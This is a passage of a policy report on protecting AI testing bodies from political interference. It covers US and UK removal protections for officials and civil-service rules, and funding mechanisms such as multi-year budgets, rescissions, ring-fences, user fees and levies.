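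The requirement for Senate consent seems to have been more useful than the fixed term. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September, reportedly because it lacked the votes.

The bureau also kept publishing bad news. In September, under an acting commissioner from its own career staff, it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss. The bureau announces its release dates in advance, and commissioners see the monthly numbers only after the staff have finished them, so dismissing the commissioner did not give the White House an easy way to change the data. An AI testing body has fewer such routines. Its director may decide which models to test and whether to release the results, and a more compliant replacement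 could change both decisions without changing any scores.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Collins*

The American constitution does not say who may dismiss executive officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could remove a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because a president responsible for carrying out the laws must be able to choose the people who do so.

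Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law required. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC mostly helped Congress by investigating and the courts by judging cases, and so used no part of the president's own power. Congress later gave many boards similar protection.

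In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court struck down the for-cause protection of the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director instead of a board. The vote was five to four. The Court left two exceptions to the president's power of removal, one for expert boards without substantial executive power and another for lower-ranking officials with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

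In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency's defenders argued that it had much less power than the consumer bureau, but the Court answered that the breadth of an agency's authority did not by itself determine whether Congress could restrict the director's removal. President Biden replaced the director the same day. After *Collins*, an American testing body with one director could not have counted on its small size to preserve the director's for-cause protection.

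### The 2025 orders and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Trump dismissed dozens of protected board members and commissioners after returning to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of at least eight agencies sued, and several won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

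In May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed two of the dismissals to take effect while the lawsuits continued, one at the National Labor Relations Board and one at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Court thought the government was likely to show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power", according to the order quoted in WBHM's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory*. In September it also let the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, take effect during her lawsuit. Trump had dismissed her in March because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally the law, but commissioners who won under it in lower courts could not count on keeping their jobs.

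On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's for-cause rule was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the constitution grants "the executive Power" to one president, that officials who use that power are the president's assistants, and that the president can answer to voters for what they do only if he is free to remove them. Roberts also relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 accepted that the president could dismiss department heads. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority classed all of this as executive work. It overruled anything left of *Humphrey's Executor* that extended beyond bodies with no executive power.

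The majority also confirmed that a fixed term does little to protect an official from dismissal. It cited James Madison's 1789 proposal that the comptroller of the Treasury should serve for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The law under which McEntarfer served used nearly the same wording. Madison expected the term to give the Senate some influence, because the comptroller would need its consent to be reappointed.

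Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. She found the early history far more mixed than Roberts did. She also predicted "chaos" as courts decided which other officials the ruling covers.

### The Federal Reserve exception

The majority said its opinion did not decide the position of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to leave in place a lower court's order keeping Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in office while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied.

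*Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the decision on Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook as a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". That tradition goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress founded in 1791 and 1816. An AI testing body has no such predecessor, so it could hardly claim the same exception.

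*Cook* shows that, where for-cause protection survives, an official accused by the president of something that would justify dismissal needs a hearing to contest the accusation. Without a hearing, Roberts wrote in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, the protection would become "little more than at-will employment". But whether Trump had sufficient cause remained open, so even Cook's position was not fully secure.

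### Alvin Brown and the National Transportation Safety Board

Alvin Brown's dismissal is a closer parallel for an AI testing body. He was a Democratic member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends safety improvements but cannot order anyone to adopt them. Its five members have five-year terms, Senate confirmation and protection against dismissal without cause. On 5 May 2025 a White House official sent Brown a short email saying that his position was terminated, without giving a reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*.

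Brown sued in June. His lawyers argued in a brief published by Democracy Forward (2025) that Congress could still protect members of an expert board that lacks substantial executive power. In December he added a claim of racial discrimination. Funk (2025) reported that Brown and Robert Primus, a dismissed member of another transport board, called their removals part of a pattern of dismissing Black leaders across the government.

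The court paused the claim about for-cause protection until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. Meanwhile, Trump nominated John DeLeeuw for Brown's seat. The Senate confirmed DeLeeuw, he took office on 16 March 2026, and Brown filed a second lawsuit to remove him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*.

On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both cases. She held that NTSB members wield executive power, so under *Slaughter* Congress could not limit the president's power to remove them. She rejected the discrimination claim because Brown's firing was neutral on its face, but allowed him to bring the claim again. By then he had been out of office for nearly 18 months, and a win would have restored him for only the last two months of his term.

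The board lost another member in March 2026, when the White House dismissed Todd Inman, alleging misconduct involving alcohol. Inman called his dismissal a "political hit job", according to Funk (2026), in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*, and his departure left the board short of members with more than 1,000 investigations open. Under a for-cause rule, the two sides would have to argue about whether the allegation was true, but a court need not settle that question if the president can dismiss members at will.

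### What Congress could still do for a testing body

*Slaughter* may still allow limits on dismissing the leaders of a body that issues no binding rules. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as help for Congress. The majority also said Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress could argue that it used none of the president's power.

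Friedrich's ruling makes that argument harder to win. If investigating crashes and recommending changes counts as executive work, testing models and publishing the results may count too. But her decision does not bind other courts, and the NTSB, unlike the American testing centre, can subpoena evidence and hear appeals from pilots who lose their licences.

If Congress gave a testing body the right to demand models from companies, it could solve the problem of access but lose its best argument for protecting the director from dismissal. The Supreme Court described executive power as carrying out a law "against private parties", so such a right would strengthen the case that the body is executive. A body inside the Commerce Department would have a weak argument even without that right, because it works for the executive every day. The protection would be legally safer if Congress placed the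 body in the legislative branch, as it did with the Congressional Budget Office, where congressional leaders choose the director.

Congress might also be able to protect the centre's director from dismissal if the director is an "inferior officer", meaning an official supervised by someone below the president. The director may be one, because the commerce secretary, not the president, appoints them. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some inferior officers, and *Slaughter* did not expressly overrule those decisions, but the Congressional Research Service considers their future uncertain. It is doubtful that the director would qualify anyway, because the old exception was for officials without administrative authority and the director runs an organisation.

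Congress can also set rules for how a board acts instead of limiting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a board can act, or requiring more than a simple majority, so that a party-balanced board would need at least one vote from the minority party. Either rule could badly slow a testing body. A president could stop a board that has a minimum-membership rule by dismissing members and not nominating replacements. If Congress used a board, it would do better to let the remaining members keep testing and publishing.

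A rule requiring advance notice would be less risky. Congress requires presidents to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued, since Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. A similar rule for a testing body would not stop a determined president from dismissing its director. It might still discourage a commerce secretary who would rather not explain the decision, and give the director a month to finish a report.

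### Civil service protection and Schedule Policy/Career

Evaluators hold most of a testing body's knowledge, so protecting them from dismissal may matter more than protecting the director. Ordinary civil service rules protect NIST's career employees, but guest researchers, staff on short appointments and employees on probation have much less protection.

The Trump administration has also created an employment category called Schedule Policy/Career, a revised version of the "Schedule F" that Trump introduced in October 2020 and Biden abolished three months later. Trump revived the plan by executive order on his first day back in office, and the government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026. The office estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 positions, or 2% of the federal workforce. The president decides which positions to transfer, so the rule does not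 move anyone by itself.

Employees in the new category are still supposed to get their jobs on merit, but they lose the usual notice procedure and the right to appeal dismissal. The legal basis is an old exception for positions of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that presidents could control more of an agency's staff by putting more positions under this exception.

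An evaluator who builds hacking tasks, runs a model on them and counts its successes does not obviously make policy. Moving that person into the category would stretch its definition, though the employee might struggle to challenge the move. Senior staff are at greater risk because the administration's criteria include helping to draft regulations or guidance and having substantial discretion over how an agency uses its legal powers. A team leader at the centre may write NIST guidelines, choose which risks to test for and brief the White House on the results. The category could therefore cover the few people who decide what a report says but exclude most of the technical team.

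Supporters of Schedule Policy/Career argue that the ordinary procedures make it too hard to dismiss employees who perform badly or obstruct an elected government. That complaint is reasonable when someone refuses to carry out a lawful policy, but it applies poorly to evaluators, who are doing their job when they report an inconvenient result. Congress could write that distinction into law by declaring that testing models and reporting the results are not policymaking duties.

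Staff outside the new category have also lost some security. Their appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, one of the two boards in the Supreme Court's May 2025 order. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a member of that board in December, WBHM reported, so the president can now remove the people who judge whether his agencies have dismissed employees fairly. *Slaughter* may eventually affect the civil service rules, according to the Congressional Research Service, because those rules rest largely on nineteenth-century decisions about inferior officers.

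### Who has led the American and British institutes

Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, was the American institute's first director. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose her in February 2024, and she left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. The Commerce Department did not choose a permanent successor, Collin Burns, until April 2026.

ABC News described Burns's exit as a dismissal, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the steps to join. If Mitchell is right, a rule allowing dismissal only for cause might not have protected Burns, because he had not yet taken up the post.

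Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Axios reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026, three months after his appointment. The department gave CyberScoop no details about why he was leaving. Arvind Raman, who became acting director, had been sworn in at NIST only three weeks earlier (ANSI, 2026).

A limit on dismissal does not help fill the director's post, and that vacancy has been the longer-lasting problem. The federal law that limits how long acting officials may serve covers only jobs that need Senate confirmation. The director's job does not, so Raman can fill in indefinitely. Congress could set a deadline for appointing a permanent director and name a career deputy to take over, with full authority to publish, whenever the post is vacant.

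The British institute has changed leaders with less disruption. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, ran it from its early months until 2025, when he moved to a senior AI post in DSIT. Adam Beaumont joined from GCHQ as interim director that September. By November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell were writing to the prime minister as directors. There is no public sign that ministers removed anyone over a test result. Rishi Sunak's government picked Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the original taskforce, and he stayed on as chair after Labour won the 2024 election. Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI and was the institute's chief technology officer, later became vice-chair.

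The institute's permanent staff are civil servants, so they have some protection from political dismissal. The law requires that they be appointed on merit, and ordinary employment law covers unfair dismissal. However, a department can still move a director to another job without accusing them of anything. Transferring an official who has just delivered an unwelcome finding could end their influence over the institute as effectively as dismissing them, and it would be much harder for outsiders to recognise.

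## Multi-year and ring-fenced public money

Evaluators who are hard to dismiss may still lose their jobs if their organisation's budget shrinks. Governments often say they have secured a body's funding for several years, but this can mean anything from a minister's promise to money reserved by law for that body alone. How well the funding is protected depends mostly on who can take it back.

### Five kinds of commitment

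A *political pledge* is a public promise of support. The UK government made two such pledges about its AI institute, neither of which bound a later government. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it said the institute would put an earlier AI taskforce "on a permanent footing". In November 2023, ministers also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money.

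A *multi-year plan* gives an amount for each future year but does not grant the money. British spending reviews produce such plans. Obernolte's bill to put the US centre into law is similar, because Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million a year it authorises.

*Multi-year availability* gives an agency more time to spend money the legislature has already granted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) November draft of the 2027 spending bill would give the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, $590 million and let it spend $102 million of that as late as September 2028.

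An *advance appropriation* is money that the legislature approves now for a later budget year. Congress funds veterans' hospitals this way, so they can stay open when a budget dispute shuts other agencies.

A *legal ring-fence* reserves a sum for one body or purpose. The Senate draft reserves at least $16.4 million of the trade agency's money for enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese imports. In Britain, "ring-fenced" usually means only that a department has agreed not to move the money without the Treasury's permission.

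| Commitment | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Political pledge | Any later minister | Dropping it |
| Multi-year plan | The finance ministry or the host department | Reopening the plan, or moving money between programmes |
| Multi-year availability | The legislature or the host agency | Cancelling unspent money, or redirecting it |
| Advance appropriation | The legislature | Passing a new law before the agency spends the money |
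| Legal ring-fence | The legislature | Changing the law, or providing less next time |

A testing body needs funding that is both ring-fenced and multi-year. The ring-fence stops its host's managers from spending the money on something else, and the multi-year commitment protects the body from a smaller grant the following year.

### How American money can be withdrawn

A *rescission* is an act of Congress that cancels money it has already granted. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can propose one and withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not approve the rescission in that time, the president must release the money. The Senate can pass a rescission bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so it is easier to cancel a testing body's funding than to repeal the act that founded it.

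The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to public radio and television stations, had one of the strongest funding arrangements in Washington. Since the 1970s Congress had funded it two years ahead, partly so that politicians could not punish stations for their programmes. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already granted for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The Senate vote was 51 to 48, and the corporation began closing within weeks. Advance appropriations have worked much better for veterans' hospitals, which few politicians want to be seen cutting.

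A president can also try to withhold money until it expires. In late August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid that was due to expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, considers this tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. Money without an expiry date is safer from this tactic. NIST's laboratory account, which pays for the US testing centre, has long had no expiry date, but officials can still delay the money. The budget timeline that NIST presented in June 2026 includes an executive branch review of its spending plan after Congress has passed the appropriation.

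The centre's share is less secure than the account it comes from. Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's directions for fiscal 2026, which give NIST's AI research "no less than $55,000,000" and the centre "up to $10,000,000". NIST could follow these directions by giving the centre $2 million and spending the other $53 million on AI research elsewhere.

These directions also appear in the report that accompanies the spending law, not in the law itself. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum. The Indian Health Service had closed a programme for disabled children that appeared in committee reports but not in the text of any appropriation. Agencies mostly follow the reports anyway, because the same committees write the next year's bill. The committees also track the money. For example, the Senate Appropriations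 Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* directs agencies under another 2027 bill to submit an operating plan within 45 days and justify any later reallocation in detail.

### How a British department moves money

Under its current plan, the British institute is due to receive £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT (2025) called the figures "a guide" and kept the freedom to move research money between years and programmes, and to give less to work that was not delivering results.

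Parliament votes on a few large totals for the whole department, not on the institute's allocation. A budget memorandum by DSIT (2026) puts AI under a heading that also covers broadband and two regulators. The department sought £238 million of capital spending under that heading for 2025–26. That figure would not change if ministers moved £10 million from AI to broadband.

Reallocation like this is routine. Between the original and revised budgets for 2025–26, the Office for Life Sciences, then also part of DSIT, lost £129 million of planned investment. Some went to the health department and the governments of Scotland and Wales, some moved into the following year, and some went elsewhere within DSIT. DSIT also surrendered £31 million to the Treasury for a pensions settlement. None of these changes need have been hostile, so an unfriendly minister could cut a testing body in the same way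 without attracting attention.

Treasury rules give the institute a little protection. Departments generally cannot move money from capital budgets to day-to-day spending, and British budgets count research as capital. The institute's allocation is research money, so a minister could not easily use it to cover, say, the department's office costs. The 2025 spending review also set capital budgets up to 2029–30, a year further ahead than day-to-day budgets.

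A funding plan can also outlast the department that made it. On 22 July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Funding normally moves with responsibility in these reorganisations, but the departments have to agree on how much to transfer, including a share of the legal, personnel and computing services that the old department supplied. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the Lords pressed the government to clarify its funding for AI and science.

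### What the institutes have received

News reports often treat announced, planned and appropriated sums as the same thing. The table separates them.

| Body | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, later the institute | From 2023 | £100 million | Announced as initial funding |
| UK institute | 2025–26 | £66 million | Planned |
| UK institute | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million | Planned in the spending review |
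| UK institute | Announced October 2026 | £120 million extra | Announced |
| US centre | Fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| US centre | Fiscal 2025 | No new separate sum | Congress extended earlier funding |
| US centre | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| US centre | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Requested |
| Canadian institute | Five years from 2024–25 | C$50 million | Announced |

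The British figures cannot simply be added together. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced start-up money for a taskforce meant to build Britain's AI capability as well as its safety work. The £240 million is the institute's whole planned budget for four years and came out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Only the £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is explicitly additional.

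In the United States, the administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, but Congress has not yet approved the increase. The $11 million is slightly above the ceiling Congress set for 2026, so it probably includes some other NIST money. A group of House members asked for full funding in April (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), but the Senate committee was still drafting its own in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

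Canada's C$50 million for its institute averages C$10 million a year over five years, but Parliament still votes the money annually. In July 2025 the finance minister asked departments to find savings rising to 15% by 2028–29, which falls within that five-year period. A department under that pressure may look for savings in programmes whose money it has not yet spent.

None of these figures measures what an institute actually spent, and the difference can be large. DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office (2025). The British institute's staffing and testing are better documented. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

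### An example of funding risk

Suppose each funding decision carries an independent 15% chance of a hostile cut. A testing body that faces four annual decisions has about a 52% chance (0.85^4) of escaping a cut. If one decision covers all four years, the chance is 85%. That single decision would need to carry a 48% risk of a cut to be as dangerous as the four annual ones.

This may overstate the benefit of multi-year funding, because a cut in a four-year settlement can last all four years. If each annual decision carries a 15% chance of a one-year cut, the body can expect 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 years of reduced funding over four years. A single decision with a 15% chance of a four-year cut gives the same average. Multi-year funding makes cuts rarer but longer, and a small team might survive one bad year more easily than four.

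But annual cuts often last longer than a year, because negotiators usually start from the previous year's figure. If nobody restores the money during the four years, annual decisions lead to about 1.3 years of reduced funding on average, more than twice as many as the single decision. This case seems more realistic for a testing body, because evaluators who lose their jobs will not wait a year to be rehired.

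The assumption that annual decisions are independent is also doubtful, because the same ministers often make several in a row. At the extreme, a hostile government would cut the budget every year and a friendly one never would. Four annual decisions would then carry the same 15% risk as one, and a four-year settlement would help only if a friendly government made it before a hostile one took office.

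Ministers can also reopen a British spending plan or move the money after the plan is set. If there is a 5% chance of this in each of the three later years, the chance of escaping a cut falls from 85% to about 73%.

### When a secure budget shrinks

A budget can lose much of its value even when nobody is hostile to the body it funds. The British institute's planned budget fell from £66 million to £60 million in the plan's first year and then stayed flat, although DSIT described it as enough to maintain current operations. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what £54 million bought in 2025–26, about 18% less than the institute's £66 million budget that year.

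Rising computing costs could strain a testing body's budget more than general inflation does. Suppose a body spends £20 million of its £60 million budget on computing, and testing newer models raises that cost by 20% a year. After three years, computing would take about £35 million, leaving £25 million for staff and other costs instead of £40 million. The body would still receive its promised budget, but it would have to test fewer models or employ fewer people.

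The extra £120 million eases this problem for the British institute. It would raise the annual budget to £100 million if spread evenly over the three years from April 2027. But the institute needed a new political decision to get it, only 16 months after the spending review had supposedly settled its funding.

### Why predictability is valuable in itself

A body that knows its budget in advance can usually do more with the same money. An evaluator who gives up a higher salary at an AI company will want to know that the job will exist in two years. A manager who is sure of only one year's money may offer short contracts, which attract fewer experienced people and leave staff looking for their next job halfway through a project. British research organisations had waited since 2022 for a multi-year budget, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the new one in its *Analysis of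 DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) because it gave them security and let them plan.

Computing suppliers often charge less to customers who commit for one to three years. American agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so a centre with an annual budget may have to pay more for the same computing time. The budget calendar also creates uncertainty. In June 2026, NIST was spending its 2026 money and preparing its 2028 request while still waiting for Congress to decide on 2027.

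Long contracts also affect which spending is cut when budgets fall. The National Audit Office reports that DSIT had committed £21.7 billion to long-term contracts it could not cancel, equal to 34% of its allocation from 2025–26 to 2028–29. If the Treasury cut that allocation by 10%, the department's other spending would have to fall by about 15%. A testing body could protect its computing by signing a long contract, but then a cut would fall mainly on its staff.

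### Yearly control and possible compromises

Legislators have good reasons to want a vote every year. Nobody yet knows what a testing body should cost, as Obernolte acknowledged when he withdrew his $100 million amendment. A sum fixed for five years could easily be far too low or wastefully high. A newly elected legislature with different priorities would also have little say over money its predecessor had already committed.

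Annual budget votes can help protect a testing body's freedom to publish. If a department blocks publication, legislators can withhold part of the money for the secretary's own office until the reports appear. They lose much of that leverage if they have already funded the department for four years. But a committee that dislikes a finding can also use the annual vote to threaten the testing body's budget.

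A *funding floor* would leave most of this control in place. Congress could change "up to $10 million" to "not less than $10 million" and move the words from the report into the law. NIST could then no longer shift that money to other AI work, but Congress could still raise or lower the floor each year. The floor should be high enough to keep a working team together, and IFP's estimate of $26 million a year for basic evaluations suggests that $10 million is too low.

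Another option is a rolling three-year budget like that of the Office for Budget Responsibility. Each year the legislature would decide funding only for the newest year, so a hostile majority could still end the funding, but the body would have time to finish its work and its staff would have time to find other jobs. In the United States, this would require Congress to appropriate each year's money in advance, and the public broadcasters' experience shows that Congress could later reverse that decision.

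Governments could also split the budget, funding staff for several years at a time and leaving computing, whose costs are hardest to predict, to an annual vote. This would keep the team together but let politicians limit how much it could test.

A multi-year settlement could also have a fixed review date, probably best set at least a year before the money runs out and well away from an election. As with a review of a founding act, the default should be to continue, in this case with funding at the same real value. Otherwise, a director waiting for the decision would have a reason to postpone an unwelcome report.

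## Fees, levies and other money outside annual appropriations

A testing body would not have to compete with other public programmes for money if AI companies paid for it, or if its founding law let it draw on a fund without a yearly vote. These two arrangements protect a body in different ways, though people often confuse them. The legislature can still vote each year on the budget of a body that companies pay for, and a fund that needs no yearly vote can hold public money.

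### Who pays and who releases the money

| Body | Who pays | Must the legislature release the money every year? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Taxpayers | Yes |
| Drug review at the Food and Drug Administration | Drug companies (77%) and taxpayers (23%) | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly nuclear companies | Yes |
| Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | Financial firms | No |
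| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Federal Reserve | No |
| Office of Financial Research | Large financial firms | No |

If companies pay for the testing body, cutting it saves taxpayers little or nothing, so politicians can't easily justify the cut as a saving. If the legislature does not have to release the money, a budget dispute cannot close the body. In both cases, the executive branch may still decide how much of the money to request or spend.

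### Drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. Since 1992 Congress has let FDA charge drug companies for this work, mainly to speed it up. The fees brought in $1.46 billion in fiscal 2025, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* reports that companies paid $4.3 million that year for each application with clinical data and just over $400,000 for each eligible product already on the market.

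The FDA pools the fees and aims to collect 80% of them from the yearly product charges, which keeps its income steady. In 2024, application fees came in 25% below the estimate, but total collections differed from their own estimate by only about 0.1%.

The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if three conditions are met each year. Congress must specify the amount in an appropriation act. The agency's overall public funding must at least match its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review, which was $287.6 million in 2025. The two minimums, known as triggers, stop Congress from using the companies' money to replace its own.

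The FDA spent $399.0 million of public money on drug review that year, so it could have cut about $111 million, or 28%, before reaching the minimum. A cut much deeper than that would have put $1.36 billion of fee spending at risk. The FDA warned in negotiations with the industry that missing the minimum would have "catastrophic impacts" (FDA, 2025).

A similar rule could protect a testing body, because a legislature that cut a few million dollars of public money would also cut off a much larger sum from companies. But the body would be the one to lose both sums, so the rule would deter only politicians who want it to work.

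The fees did not protect the FDA's staff in April 2025, when the government began laying off about 3,500 of them. Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*, reported that the layoffs included many of the agency's fee negotiators and that the agency was in danger of missing its spending minimums. It met them, but a House spending bill for 2026 raised the same worry. Agency sources told Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* that the FDA might have to cut other programmes to keep its spending on reviews high enough, so protecting one part of an agency can move the cuts to other parts.

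Because Congress must release the fees each year, a government shutdown can also interrupt the work they fund. During the shutdown in autumn 2025, the FDA used fees carried over from the year before to keep reviewing drugs, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee. Its reserve was enough for about 11.5 weeks.

Congress also has to renew the fees every five years, and the current authority ends in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate the fees and performance goals. The goals are meant to shorten reviews and make them more transparent, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The most important is for the FDA to decide 90% of applications on time, generally within six months for priority drugs and ten months for others.

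The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems found in a factory inspection, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Accompanying legislative proposals would halve the application fee for a drug with an early trial in the United States and limit the small-business waiver to American companies. Each renewal therefore gives the government of the day a chance to attach its own economic policy to the agency's funding.

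### Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Congress sets its budget every year, about $944 million for fiscal 2025. A 2019 law requires the commission to recover nearly all of that money, apart from the cost of some exempt activities, from the companies it regulates. Companies pay by the hour for work such as reviewing an application, and each operating reactor also pays an annual fee of more than $5 million. The fees save taxpayers money but give the commission no independence from Congress.

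Fees are also less dependable when an industry has few payers. Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, leaving fewer to share the commission's costs, which did not fall in proportion. The 2019 law capped the annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation. The cap protects the remaining reactors, but if more of them close, the commission will have to spend less or Congress will have to make up the difference.

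A government can also use fees to put pressure on a regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for decisions on new reactors, and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it can recover. The commission would then lose money on a review that overran. An AI testing body that charged developers by the hour could face the same pressure to finish early.

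### The Financial Conduct Authority's levies

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises more than 40,000 British financial firms and has the most financial freedom of the bodies discussed here. Its founding legislation lets it make rules that require firms to pay for its work. Each year the FCA sets its own budget, about £780 million for 2025–26, and consults on how to divide the cost among firms. Neither Parliament nor the Treasury has to approve the total.

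The FCA groups firms by type of business and charges each group by a suitable measure of size. Financial advisers, for example, pay according to their income. Because so many firms pay, losing almost any one of them would have little effect on the others. The FCA also has little financial reason to impose fines, because it passes them to the Treasury after deducting enforcement costs.

Ministers have other ways to influence the FCA. The Treasury appoints its chair and chief executive, and a 2023 act required it to pay more attention to economic growth and competitiveness. Levies do not prevent abolition either. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, a related body also funded by levies, and move most of its work into the FCA.

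The FCA also backed down on a 2024 proposal to name more of the firms it was investigating. It dropped the main part of the plan in March 2025 after firms and ministers objected. The firms pay fees that fund the FCA but had no vote on its budget, so lobbying looks like a more likely explanation than the firms' role as funders.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulates products such as mortgages and credit cards. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its director tells the Federal Reserve how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap. The money is still public, because the Federal Reserve normally passes its profits to the Treasury.

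A group representing payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that public money may be spent only through appropriations made by law. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law authorising spending from a specified source for specified purposes, and that it need not be annual. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the ruling let an agency pay for its own agenda without congressional control. Under this ruling, Congress could give an AI testing body the same kind of standing funding.

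Congress can also cut funding that doesn't need annual approval. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In July 2025 Republicans lowered it to 6.5% in a large tax and spending law, which cut the maximum for that year from about $823 million to $446 million. They used a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement.

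The bureau's own leadership then tried to stop its funding altogether. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting head in February 2025 and requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter, saying that the bureau had enough in reserve. On 7 November the Justice Department gave a legal reason for not requesting more. Dodd-Frank lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which officials had always taken to mean revenue. The department instead read "earnings" as profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022 because it was paying banks more in interest than it earned on its bonds.

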